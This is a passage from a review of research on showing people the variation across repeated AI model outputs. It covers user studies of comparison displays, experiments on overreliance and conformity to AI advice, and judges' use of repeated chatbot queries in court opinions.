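The user study compared these views with a plain list whose sections people could collapse. The 24 participants, all graduate students, first chose and edited one of nine draft emails. The display made no significant difference to how long they took or how willing they were to send the result. For a harder task, they had ten minutes to list differences between 25 answers from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4. They listed significantly more differences with the new views, but they also worked longer, 9.7 minutes on average against 8.8. The new views may have encouraged people to keep working on a tedious task. The score was the number of differences people listed, some of which may not have been real.

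Eight case studies with people's own material showed when the colours help. One participant, who wanted to build a prompt into a web application, found that it failed in one of 50 answers. If that was its true failure rate, someone running the prompt five times would have had only a 10 per cent chance of seeing a failure. But the answers for stories and poems had so little in common that the algorithm coloured nothing. In other cases it coloured so much that the groups were hard to tell apart.

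### One answer or ten

Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman tested whether seeing ten answers changes what people think of a model (*The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, posted March 2025). Each of the 19 participants, nearly all graduate students, considered one question with three displays: a single GPT-4 answer, ten plain answers, and ten answers coloured using Positional Diction Clustering. After each display, they filled in questionnaires about their workload, trust in the system and how human it seemed.

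The scales showed no statistically significant differences between the displays, but this is weak evidence that the display makes no difference. With 19 participants, a simple paired comparison has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, which would be a large effect for a change of layout, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. The participants were also divided among four questions, and the main answer to some of these hardly varied.

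In the interviews, people drew opposite conclusions from the answers they saw. Some took agreement as a sign of reliability. One participant, who asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn, said that if they always got the same main answer they wouldn't even check Google. Others took differences as a sign of broad knowledge. A participant who asked about the inventor of the light bulb thought the varied answers made the model look capable, "whether some of the facts are true or not". Another, who asked for advice on work and life, trusted several answers more than a single one because they could always find something they approved of.

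One question was a logic puzzle about which of three people has an elder brother. Keira is the oldest child in her family and has a brother, Clarissa is the youngest in hers and has a brother, and Olive is the youngest in hers and has a sister. The answer must be Clarissa, but eight of the ten plain answers reproduced in the paper begin by naming Keira, and several of these go on to contradict themselves. A reader who went with the majority would be wrong. One participant took the disagreement as a warning and concluded that the model had no idea what it was talking about. This participant would have been more inclined to trust a single answer.

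### RELIC: one answer with its claims marked

RELIC displays one answer in full and uses the other runs to mark the claims in it. It works in six steps:

1. The system sends the user's request to the model many times and displays one of the answers. A case study in the paper used 20 others for comparison.
2. A language model splits the displayed answer into separate claims, for example that the footballer Rodrigo Hernández is Spanish and that he plays for Manchester City.
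3. The language model turns each claim into a question, such as "What is Rodrigo's nationality?"
4. A question-answering program looks for the answer in every other run. Some runs contain none.
5. An entailment model groups answers that mean the same, such as "Spanish" and "from Spain", and works out whether each group supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
6. The system draws a small bar above the key words of the claim. Blue shows the share of runs that support it and orange the share that contradict it, while a gap stands for runs that do not mention the matter.

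Users can click on a bar to see the alternatives, how many runs gave each one, and the original sentences. They can also select an unmarked passage that matters to them, and the system proposes a question about it and searches the other runs. If they edit the text, they can get new marks.

If RELIC displayed the housing office's fifth summary, the claim that the tenant waited seventeen days would have a long orange bar, and the caseworker could open the four sentences that blame the landlord. But Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that RELIC takes its claims only from the displayed answer, so if that summary left out the ruined carpet, RELIC would not show that the other four mention it.

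Ten people tried RELIC by checking a biography of the designer Don Featherstone. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated it 5.7 on average for ease of use but 4.6 for their confidence when using it. Nine considered the bars and the lists of alternatives among its most useful parts. Participants disagreed about what it meant when most runs left out a claim. One removed such claims, while another kept them as long as no run contradicted them. Four people selected the wrong passage when they first tried to ask their own question.

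The editing function may also give users false reassurance. Several participants made doubtful claims vaguer, such as by changing "2007" to "2000s", and one felt comfortable when all the orange bars turned blue. Blue means only that the text agrees with the model's other answers. A caseworker could make every bar blue without opening the tenant's email, and if the model repeats an error in every run, the bar is blue from the start. Three participants asked for evidence from outside sources. Because the study didn't compare RELIC with another display, it can't show whether RELIC helps people catch more errors.

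### Merged summaries and text graphs

A merged summary replaces the separate answers with a new text. *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) presents one designed for blind and low-vision people, who often use multimodal large language models (MLLMs, which can process images) to describe photographs and cannot check the result by looking. The software collects three descriptions from each of three models. Another language model splits these into facts and combines them into one description, with "or" between conflicting versions, such as a coffee table with a marble or glass or wood top. Users can choose to see how many descriptions support each version. The software then shortens this text to a summary with headings for agreements, disagreements and unique mentions.

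Fifteen blind or low-vision people tested three displays on nine difficult images, including blurred photographs, maps and images that raised questions of taste. They had up to four minutes per image to point out unreliable claims. The middle columns of the table count claims that participants called incorrect or speculative, and leave out matters of opinion.

| Display | Claims flagged per image | Factual flags that were right | Factual flags that were wrong | Perceived reliability (1–7) |
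|---|---|---|---|---|
| One description | 0.53 | 18 | 5 | 5.78 |
| List of nine descriptions | 2.24 | 69 | 17 | 4.76 |
| Merged description and summary | 2.62 | 91 | 13 | 3.93 |

People flagged significantly more claims with either display of nine descriptions than with one. The share of factual flags that were right also rose, from 78 per cent with one description to 80 per cent with the list and 88 per cent with the merged version, so people did not just become suspicious of everything. Perceived reliability fell significantly at each step.

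These results are encouraging, but nine descriptions contain more errors than a single description, so people had more to flag. The counts do not show what share of the errors they caught. The descriptions also came from three models, so the study did not isolate run-to-run variation. All the images were difficult, so lower trust was appropriate, but people might also lose trust in accurate descriptions of easy images.

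When participants had several descriptions, inconsistency between them was the reason for about 95 per cent of their flags. This sometimes misled them. One participant flagged a correct mention of Romania as unreliable because only some of the descriptions of a map included it.

Eleven of the 15 participants ranked the short summary first. Thirteen found the list too long, especially with a screen reader, which reads the text aloud in order. Participants disagreed about how to show support. Five preferred counts for each model, four preferred percentages, four wanted no indicator and two liked phrases such as "moderately supported", which others found ambiguous.

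If the language model that writes the merged summary treats "the landlord waited" and "the tenant waited" as the same fact, the conflict will be missing from the list of disagreements, and the caseworker would have to go back to the original summaries to find it.

Reif and colleagues combine the answers into a graph called GROVE. Each answer is a path through the words, and paths separate where the answers differ and rejoin where they match. In three online studies, with 47, 44 and 40 participants, people were better at judging which of two sets of answers was more varied with the graph, but they identified particular differences and understood a single set more accurately with a plain list. GROVE could therefore suit an auditor who wants a quick impression of how much a system's short messages vary. It works best on short texts with a similar structure, so it is a poor fit for a page-long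 complaint summary.

### Comparing images during an audit

Auditors of image generators look for patterns, such as stereotypes, that may not be visible in any single picture. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that shows the images from two prompts side by side. One student saw nothing wrong with the images for "Pakistani people" until comparing them with those for "Indian people" and noticing that their quality was much worse.

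In the main study, 45 students used WeAudit to examine Stable Diffusion, an image generator. They wrote 164 reports, 74 per cent of which compared prompts. The study had no control group, so it did not measure how many problems the students would have missed without comparing prompts. A difference between two small sets of images may be due to chance, so an auditor should run both prompts again before attributing the difference to their wording.

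WeAudit focuses more than the other tools on helping people explain a fault. All 11 people in an earlier trial struggled to say which part of an image was harmful and why, even when they sensed that something was wrong. The report form therefore has questions about what users observed, why it could be harmful and to whom, and what the images would look like if the developers fixed the problem. Users can also highlight the relevant images. Most of the students said that this structure helped them put their thoughts into words. When 84 other people checked the reports, on average about 80 per cent of a report's readers could understand why its author saw harm. Dozens of reports were still difficult to interpret, perhaps because the form had no question about a specific use of the images. Eight of the ten industry practitioners who reviewed the results valued the answers about why an image was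 harmful and to whom.

*Vipera* (Huang, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) adds automatic counting to a grid of images. A language model arranges the contents of the images in a tree, such as a doctor in the foreground and medical equipment in the background. The auditor can add a criterion, such as the doctor's gender, and a second language model labels every image by that criterion. A bar chart shows the totals for each prompt, and pointing at a bar highlights the images it represents. The system also suggests new criteria and prompts.

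The initial tree is based on only four randomly chosen images. In a set of 30, an object that appears in one image has a 13 per cent chance of being in that sample. Auditors can add a missing object to the tree themselves, but only if they notice it.

Twenty-four people, mostly students with some experience of auditing, each used three versions of the tool for 15 minutes. They rated their own performance significantly higher with the full version than with a basic one, and tried more criteria. But everyone used the basic version first and the full version last, so practice may explain part of the improvement. They saved fewer findings per prompt with the full version, 0.8 against 1.2, possibly because they had already found the obvious problems.

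Many participants noticed mistakes in the automatic labels, but only about half of them tried to correct the labels, and many trusted the wrong results. An auditor who reports that 12 of 15 pictured doctors are men should therefore check the labels by eye, which is quick for 15 images but slow for several hundred.

### Choosing a display

None of these studies timed all the designs on the same task, so the reading loads in this table are estimates based on how much material each display shows the user.

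| Display | Reading load | What the user may miss | Help in saying what is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answers side by side | High, and grows with every run | Small differences in a mass of similar text | Gives full context, but the user must find and match the passages |
| Passages coloured by similarity | High, though users can skip repeated material | Contradictions between sentences of the same colour | The interleaved list isolates the changed word but removes its context |
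| One answer with marked claims | Low at first, then more for each claim the user opens | Points that the displayed answer omits | Connects a claim with the sentences that contradict it |
| Merged summary | Low | Original wording, and conflicts that the software overlooks | Names the disagreement, but the user needs the originals to confirm it |
| Text graph | Low for short texts, high for long ones | The sense of each answer as a whole | Shows where wording splits, but a list is better for details |
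| Image grid with charts | Low for a few images | Features that nobody counted, and labelling errors | Points to the images behind a pattern, but the auditor must explain the harm |

One summary with marked claims looks like the best starting point for a caseworker with a few minutes. It leaves the text intact and lets the caseworker go from a doubtful sentence to the conflicting versions. It would need a separate list of points that appear only in other runs, like the unique mentions in Chen and colleagues' summary, and a way to open every run in full.

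Only the tenant's email can settle who waited, so the display should also show the relevant passage of the complaint next to the disputed claim. A form like WeAudit's could then have one box for the disputed sentence, one for the passage that contradicts it and one for the effect on the tenant. Someone reconsidering the decision later could use that record instead of comparing the summaries again.

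### Small studies and self-reports

Small studies are good at revealing how people use a display and what mistakes they make. One participant's behaviour showed that matching colours can lead a reader to skip a sentence, but not how common the habit is. Graduate students who volunteer for an hour may also behave differently from caseworkers with forty complaints to process.

Significant results from small samples also need care. After their main test found no effect, Swoopes and colleagues compared many subgroups and individual questions, and a few comparisons gave p-values between 0.02 and 0.04. In twenty independent tests of effects that do not exist, at least one p-value will fall below 0.05 about 64 per cent of the time. Swoopes and colleagues present their significant results only as leads for larger studies.

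People's reports of their own trust are a poor guide to what they will do. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested a display that links the claims in a model's answer to evidence from scholarly papers. Its 26 participants reported significantly less trust in the model than they did with an ordinary display, but their reliance on its answers did not change significantly. The claims that participants flagged in Chen and colleagues' study are therefore better evidence than the fall in perceived reliability, since participants had to identify a specific fault. To find out whether a display reduces overreliance, researchers need to know which answers are wrong and record whether people accept them. Larger controlled experiments are meant to do this.

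## Controlled experiments on how reviewers respond to visible disagreement

Showing uncertainty can reduce overreliance either by making reviewers accept fewer outputs of every kind or by helping them tell which outputs are wrong. Only the second effect improves their judgement, and a single figure for trust, acceptance or even accuracy isn't enough to tell which effect occurred.

Suppose a caseworker checks 100 complaint summaries, 80 right and 20 wrong. The table shows what might happen with no display and with three different displays. A decision is correct if the caseworker accepts a right summary or rejects a wrong one.

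| | Right summaries accepted | Wrong summaries accepted | Gap between the two rates | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 72 of 80 (90%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 20 points | 78 |
| Display A | 56 of 80 (70%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 20 points | 66 |
| Display B | 80 of 80 (100%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 20 points | 84 |
| Display C | 72 of 80 (90%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 60 points | 86 |

With display A, the caseworker accepts four fewer wrong summaries but rejects 16 more correct ones. Display B makes the caseworker more trusting. Because most summaries are correct, correct decisions rise from 78 to 84, although the caseworker also accepts two more wrong summaries. Only display C improves discrimination, the ability to tell correct summaries from wrong ones. B and C lead to almost the same number of correct decisions, but the office acts on 16 wrong summaries with B and only six with C.

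### Conflicting answers from one model

In *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants gave their own answer, read one, two or three passages from an AI assistant, and answered three comprehension questions. The right passages named the United Kingdom and the wrong ones named Germany. The researchers had generated the passages with ChatGPT and edited them so that they differed only in the main answer, the details that followed from it and the phrasing.

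Conflict between passages lowered people's rating of the AI's capacity by 0.16 standard deviations and raised their comprehension by 0.13. Both effects are small, and the effect on comprehension appeared only after the analysis controlled for how many passages were right and which came first. Comprehension improved with two conflicting passages but not significantly with three. When Lee and colleagues resampled their data to simulate models that were 50 to 98 per cent accurate, two passages led to better comprehension than one at every level, and three led to worse.

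A manageable difficulty may make people read more closely. One participant said the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information". Three passages may have been too much to read, and they always contain a majority, which lets the reader avoid thinking. Another participant was confident "because Germany came out twice".

In the study, disagreement between passages made people less willing to follow the AI, but no better at judging when they should. When people read a single passage or several that agreed, 36 of the 38 who had started with the wrong answer switched to the right one, and 18 of the 19 who had started with the right answer switched to the wrong one (about 95 per cent in each case). When one of three passages dissented, 27 of 38 people followed a right majority (71 per cent) and 11 of 16 followed a wrong one (69 per cent).

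These groups are small, but the result makes sense. Participants had only the passages to go on because the rules barred them from searching for information, and some chose the passage that seemed more logical or fluent. By contrast, a caseworker with two contradictory summaries can check them against the tenant's email.

### Panels of advisers and pressure to conform

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested whether a panel of AI advisers leads people to bring their own judgement into line with the group's, a tendency called conformity. In their main study, 260 people recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site each made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to meet a speed-dating partner again. They gave a first answer, read advice from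 one, three or five AIs, and then gave a final answer. Each adviser was a small statistical model that was right exactly 70 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o put the model's reasons into words.

Participants answered more accurately with three advisers than with one on the income task (73.7 against 70.6 per cent) and the dating task, but there was no significant difference on the reoffending task. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

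The next table covers the groups with three advisers. It includes only cases in which a participant's first answer differed from the panel's majority, and shows the average share of those cases in which the participant then switched.

| Task | Panel | Switched to a right majority | Switched to a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3–0 | 90% | 79% |
| Income | 2–1 | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | 3–0 | 54% | 58% |
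| Reoffending | 2–1 | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | 3–0 | 59% | 68% |
| Dating | 2–1 | 37% | 35% |

A unanimous panel roughly doubled the chance that people would abandon their own correct answer. It also made them more likely to correct a mistake, and the two effects were similar in size. This is the pattern of display B. Overall accuracy still rose on most tasks because unanimous panels were usually right.

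With five advisers, a single dissenter made people less likely to switch to the majority's answer. In the reoffending task, people switched in 67 per cent of cases when the panel was unanimous, 38 per cent when it split four to one and 21 per cent when it split three to two. Final answers were more accurate than first answers after a four-to-one split but not after a three-to-two split. Tsuchiya and Baba attributed the lack of improvement to confusion and too much information.

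A simpler explanation may be that people who kept their own answer after a three-to-two split lost very little accuracy by doing so. If the advisers made independent errors, a three-to-two majority would be right 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single adviser. Participants' own first answers were right 64 per cent of the time, so when a participant disagreed with a three-to-two majority, the majority would be right in only about 57 per cent of cases, compared with 88 per cent for a four-to-one majority.

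Average confidence on the income task, measured on a scale from 0 to 6, also rose from 3.90 to 4.41 after unanimous advice from three AIs and fell from 3.47 to 3.26 after a split. Some participants described treating the majority as a vote, while others felt pushed. One wrote that when the panel formed a majority, "I felt I had to go along". In a second study with 88 more people, giving the advisers faces, names and a conversational tone changed neither accuracy nor reliance.

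### False confidence from agreement

Unanimity was a useful clue in those tasks, so people had some reason to follow it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) used a task where it was not a useful clue. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person judged 16 listings with advice from GPT-5.1, which had assessed each car in three separate requests, using only the photographs, only the specifications, or both. Half of the participants saw only the verdict based on both, and the other half saw all three verdicts.

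The researchers chose the listings so that the combined verdict was right 75 per cent of the time, whether or not the other two verdicts agreed. Agreement therefore gave participants no information about whether the advice was right.

| Photograph and specification verdicts | What participants saw | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Combined verdict only | 70.8% | 62.5% |
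| Agreed | All three verdicts | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| Disagreed | Combined verdict only | 68.8% | 53.8% |
| Disagreed | All three verdicts | 69.4% | 53.3% |

People accepted more advice, both right and wrong, when they could see that the verdicts agreed. Seeing a conflict barely changed their behaviour. Mishra and colleagues had preregistered the opposite prediction, that the extra verdicts would help most when they conflicted.

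Accuracy nevertheless rose from 61.8 per cent with the combined verdict alone to 66.9 per cent with all three verdicts and a written explanation of each. Participants improved by accepting more of the advice, and accepting all of it without looking at any of the cars would have scored 75 per cent. The rise alone therefore does not show that the fuller display was a success.

The two verdicts in this experiment looked like separate opinions, but both came from one model and could share its mistakes, as repeated runs do. Showing a caseworker "ten of ten runs agree" is likely to have a similar effect. Adding a caption that the runs are not independent evidence may not prevent this, because Mishra and colleagues cite research in which people treated agreement between dependent sources as confirmation even after being told that only independent support should count.

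This conclusion has two limits. First, agreement between runs usually carries some information in ordinary use, as the benchmark tests showed, so it is partly sensible to accept a unanimous answer more readily. Second, agreement adds little confidence when people already trust a single answer. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, 14 of the 15 people who read a single passage that contradicted their own answer adopted the passage's answer, which left almost no room for a second or third passage to persuade more of them. False confidence from agreement is therefore a greater danger for reviewers who know something about the subject and would otherwise have trusted their own knowledge.

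People ignored the conflicts because the display did not show what a conflict meant for the reliability of the advice, and because each explanation supported only its own verdict. Mishra and colleagues propose showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, stating how a conflict affects reliability, and explaining the conflict itself. In the housing case, the display would leave out the agreement rate when all the summaries match. When the summaries conflict, it would show the caseworker that they differ on who waited seventeen days, and how often the office has found summaries with such a conflict to be wrong.

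### Doubts that lead people to check

If an office marks only doubtful summaries, reviewers might assume that every unmarked one is safe. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) offer some evidence on this from an earlier experiment, *I'm Not Sure, But*. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also received answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong on half the questions. One of these groups saw plain answers. For the other two, half of the answers opened by expressing doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but") or impersonally ("There is uncertainty, but").

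People who saw plain answers from the AI got 64 per cent of the questions right. First-person doubt raised this significantly, to 73 per cent, while the rise to 68 per cent with impersonal doubt was not significant. People without the AI scored 74 per cent. The AI's frequent errors make that comparison unfavourable to it, but the results still show how strong overreliance can be. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who saw plain answers were right 33 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for people without the AI.

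The researchers added expressions of doubt to answers at random, so doubtful answers were no more likely to be wrong than confident ones. Even so, the doubt seems to have helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones a little better. In the first-person group, it lowered acceptance of wrong answers from 56 to 48 per cent and of right answers from 92 to 89 per cent. In the impersonal group, acceptance fell from 67 to 52 per cent for wrong answers and from 95 to 83 per cent for right ones. These figures come from an exploratory analysis, and part of the effect is the general caution associated with display A, especially in the impersonal group.

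Even a random warning helped, because it sent people to other evidence. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34 per cent of the doubtful answers and 23 per cent of the others. Lee and colleagues' participants could not search, and conflict made them less likely to follow the majority by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. The contrast suggests that a warning about disagreement is useful mainly as a prompt to check, and can do little for a reviewer who has nothing to check against.

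There was no sign that the unmarked answers gained credibility. When the AI was wrong and expressed no doubt, people in the impersonal group were right 33 per cent of the time, the same as people who never saw any doubt, and people in the first-person group were right 44 per cent of the time. But participants had only eight questions, and the warnings were no guide to accuracy. A reviewer who has learned over months that the warnings are usually justified might come to trust answers without them.

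Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared explanations with links to sources. They gave 308 people eight hard factual questions each, along with AI answers that were right half the time. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the AI.

| What came with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
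|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 points |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 points |

The gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers starts below zero because the researchers picked questions that most people in a pilot test got wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible than the right ones. Explanations raised acceptance of both kinds. Links raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, which is the pattern expected from a display that helps people tell the two apart.

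Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When participants who had links opened at least one for a question, they answered it correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent when they opened none. Participants chose when to click, so the links may not account for the whole difference. But the result supports printing the relevant lines of the tenant's email next to a disputed claim, where the caseworker will see them without clicking.

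The same experiment provides some evidence on contradictions within a single answer. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. People accepted the wrong answer 70 per cent of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83 per cent of the time when it did not. The researchers had not planned these contradictions, so the questions with contradictory explanations may differ from the rest in other ways. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the data cannot show whether contradictions would also lead people to reject right answers. The Brazilian contradiction is also unusually easy to resolve because the reader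 can compare the two figures on the screen, whereas a reader with two summaries that disagree about who waited seventeen days cannot tell from the summaries alone which is correct.

### Highlights, and the display people prefer

Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, tested how much detail a warning should contain. Twelve people read AI answers about an invented company, many with planted errors, and took a three-question quiz on each. They could open the company's documents and had five minutes per answer. GPT-5 checked every sentence against the documents and marked any that contradicted them or lacked support. Each person worked through 20 answers with each of four displays, making 960 trials in total.

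| Display | Quiz accuracy | Documents opened per 20 answers |
|---|---|---|
| No highlights | 0.781 | – |
| One colour for all suspect sentences | 0.844 | – |
| Different colours for contradicted and unsupported sentences | 0.875 | 12.25 |
| Two colours and written explanations | 0.869 | 9.08 |

All three kinds of highlighting were clearly better than none. The differences between one kind and the next were small enough that they could be due to chance, so the study does not show that two colours are better than one or that explanations add nothing.

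When participants ranked the displays by usefulness at the end, they favoured those with more information and ranked the one with written explanations highest. An organisation that chose its display through a satisfaction survey would have picked that one and paid for explanations that brought no measured gain in accuracy. As in the *PaperTrail* study, people's own reports were a poor guide to how a display affected their decisions. Explanations may also have discouraged checking, since participants opened the documents less often when they had them, and some said that the explanations let them answer at once. However, the statistical evidence for a difference in checking was weak, and opening a document does not prove that anyone read it.

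Kamei and colleagues then gave the same 12 people another 20 answers, with the labels reversed on half of them. Quiz accuracy was 0.79 on answers with reversed labels and 0.90 on the rest. The two sets contained different questions, so their difficulty may explain part of the gap. The result is still a reason for caution about displays based on repeated runs. In the main experiment, GPT-5 had the source documents and labelled 97 per cent of sentences correctly. Software that only compares runs with each other would miss any error that every run repeats, and would mark true statements that other runs contradict.

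Marking uncertainty in finer detail can also backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty cues for single tokens, relations within an answer and the whole answer. Token-level cues made people agree with the AI more often without helping them find errors. Relation-level cues led people to click fewer links, search the web less and report relying more on the AI and its uncertainty information. Whole-answer cues, unlike token-level cues, made people less confident in their own final answers.

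These findings suggest that when a display such as RELIC marks individual claims, a caseworker may rely on the marks instead of opening the email to check. The marks still help the caseworker find a disputed sentence quickly, but the caseworker should have to look at the source before accepting or correcting the sentence.

### Audit findings drafted by AI

People who audit AI systems now also get help from AI, and they can over-rely on it just as reviewers can. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 students from one university course look for failures in a shopping chatbot. In one of two 12-minute sessions, AI tools assessed each conversation for failures and drafted a report, which the student could edit before submitting.

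The students submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports without changing a word. The assessment tool reported a failure in 275 of 310 conversations, and in 264 of those 275 the student recorded the same type of failure. They matched the tool on severity in 222. Some students thought the tool reported too many failures, and one said it raised false alarms by flagging safe conversations as unsafe. Another said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it".

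High agreement does not prove overreliance, because the tool may have been right. Park and colleagues had no independent verdict on the conversations, so they could not measure how many wrong assessments the students accepted. Most of the students had never done this kind of audit, and 12 minutes left little time for editing. But if reviewers pass nine reports in ten unchanged, their approval does not show an organisation that relies on it as a safeguard that anyone tested the findings.

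It probably matters whether reviewers make their own judgement before or after seeing the AI's. Students who received a finished assessment had only to agree or disagree with it. In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, people gave an answer before seeing any advice, and when the panel of three was split, they kept a correct answer against a wrong majority more often than not. An auditor could likewise record a type of failure and a severity before opening the AI's version. This takes longer, and the auditor may still abandon the first judgement when the advice is unanimous, but the record would show where it had changed.

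### From volunteers to professional reviewers

None of these experiments tested clinicians, lawyers or accountants on their own kind of work. Most participants were online volunteers answering questions that had no consequences for them, and some could not look anything up. Professionals know more, can usually consult the file and may have to answer for their mistakes, which should all help them tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

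The car experiment offers some support for this, as participants who knew more about cars were more likely to reject wrong advice. Expertise also seems to affect what kind of display is useful. In their review, Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians accepted an AI's findings about an image more readily than its overall conclusion because they preferred evidence they could weigh for themselves. They also cite work on medical imaging in which more detailed output helped less experienced people most. A display that suits a new caseworker may therefore add little for a senior one.

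Other features of professional work make overreliance more likely. The experiments were short, with a median of about 7 minutes in Lee and colleagues' study and 17 in the car study. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants worked for about 50 minutes without a break, and Kamei and colleagues capped the work at eight hours. People can tire in that time, but the researchers varied the order of the displays to cancel out the effects of fatigue rather than measure them. Habituation, the gradual loss of attention to a repeated warning, may take weeks to develop.

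The AI outputs in the experiments also contained far more errors than most offices would tolerate. Suppose a display marks 60 per cent of wrong summaries and 10 per cent of right ones. If half of all summaries are wrong, as half of the answers were in the medical experiment, 86 per cent of the warnings are justified. If only 2 per cent are wrong, 1,000 summaries produce 12 justified warnings and 98 false alarms. With about nine in ten warnings false, a caseworker might reasonably stop checking them. The same display could work well in an experiment and fail in an office, even if the software and the people were equally good.

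Time pressure would make this worse, because checking takes time. In Kim and colleagues' 2024 experiment, impersonal doubt increased the average time per question from 1.84 to 2.23 minutes. The same increase per complaint would add about 16 minutes a day for someone processing forty complaints daily. Kamei and colleagues' participants ran out of time in 105 of the 960 trials, with no clear difference between displays. Everyone had the same five-minute limit, so the study cannot show which display would work best with only one minute.

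An office could run its own experiment with past complaints whose facts it has already established. It would randomly assign each summary to be shown with or without the display, and record separately how often caseworkers accepted right and wrong summaries. To detect a fall in the acceptance of wrong summaries from 70 to 50 per cent, it would need about 90 wrong summaries for each version, or more if a few caseworkers judged them all. If 2 per cent of summaries are naturally wrong, it would need 4,500 summaries for each version. Planting extra errors would reduce that number, but caseworkers who keep finding errors will be more alert than usual. A practical compromise is to plant a few known errors in the normal flow of work over several months and correct them before anyone acts on them. This would take longer, but it could also show whether caseworkers paid less attention to the warnings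 over time.

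## Court cases in which judges repeated the question

In September and October 2024, two American judges published opinions in which each described asking AI chatbots a question several times and getting different answers. The variation eventually reassured one judge and made the other more sceptical. Both opinions include the question and the results, so readers can check whether each judge's conclusion follows from them.

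### Thirty definitions of "physically restrained"

Joseph Deleon pointed a gun at a convenience store cashier and left about a minute later with the money from the register. Nothing in the record indicates that he touched the cashier. Federal sentencing guidelines raise the offence level for robbery by two if the robber "physically restrained" anyone, and the trial judge applied that increase. In *United States v. Deleon*, the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit explained that its earlier decisions count a victim as restrained whenever the robber leaves no alternative but to comply (Rosenbaum, 2024). All three judges thought those decisions were wrong but were bound by them, so they upheld the sentence.

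One of the three, Kevin Newsom, wrote separately about how to find the ordinary meaning of the phrase. He knew of no reputable dictionary that defined it as a whole, and defining the words one by one does not always work. Separate entries for "white" and "noise", for example, would not explain "white noise". He therefore asked ChatGPT, whose answer matched what he already thought. To avoid accepting it for that reason, he asked Claude, and then asked Claude again. Claude's second answer was shorter and no longer mentioned straps or restraining jackets. This "rocked me back on my heels a little bit", he wrote, because a printed dictionary does not change within seconds. He worried that the model was not accurately predicting how people use the phrase.

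On 9 August 2024 Newsom asked ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash the question ten times each, in a new chat each time. An appendix prints all 30 answers. They differ in length, layout and choice of examples, but every answer from ChatGPT and Claude mentions physical force, means or barriers, and Gemini's give examples such as holding, tying and locking. Newsom concluded that the answers shared a "common core", the use of tangible force through a body or an object, which also matched the result of looking up the two words separately.

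The judge gave two reasons for no longer worrying about the differences between answers. First, chatbots' usual settings let some chance into each answer. Second, the ideal way to find an ordinary meaning would be to ask every speaker of American English, and their answers would also differ slightly but share a common core. He therefore thought that slight variation might make the models better guides to ordinary speech.

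The technical explanation is sound, but the comparison with a survey is weak because ten runs of one model are not equivalent to ten speakers. All ten of Gemini's answers open with the same 19-word sentence, which would not happen with ten strangers. The variation also depends on the temperature setting, which is unrelated to how Americans talk. The runs therefore show how stable each model's definition is, but even when all ten of a model's answers match, up to 26 per cent of its runs could still give a definition with a different core.

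The answers are also weaker evidence about Deleon's robbery than their agreement suggests. None of the 30 mentions a gun or a threat. One of Claude's contrasts physical restraint with verbal commands. So does an extra answer that Newsom's law clerk obtained from an OpenAI model at temperature zero, which also rules out "psychological tactics". The other 29 give examples that fit Newsom's reading, but they do not address whether a threat could count as physical restraint.

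Differences between the answers were marginal in this case but could decide another. Four of Claude's ten answers list blocking someone's path as an example of physical restraint, while none of ChatGPT's or Gemini's do. Rosenbaum describes a case from another appeals court in which robbers pointed guns at people, told them not to move and blocked one victim's path. A judge in that case who asked Claude only once might have missed the most relevant example.

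A more serious objection is that Newsom repeated a single wording. A later study, *Not ready for the bench* (2025), found that the format of a question can change models' conclusions about legal text, and more runs of the same wording would not have revealed this.

Newsom's opinion predates that study but addresses part of its criticism. He called the choice of question critically important and noted that other researchers had asked models to apply a phrase to the facts of a case. In Deleon's case, that would mean asking "Was anyone physically restrained?" He asked for the general meaning because that is what he looks up in a dictionary, and said he would accept a better question. He also conceded that his experiment was "not perfectly scientific", that he could not adjust the temperature in the free chatbots, and that he had originally asked Claude the second question in the same chat as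 the first, which might have affected the answer. He recommends language models only to supplement dictionaries and the other usual tools.

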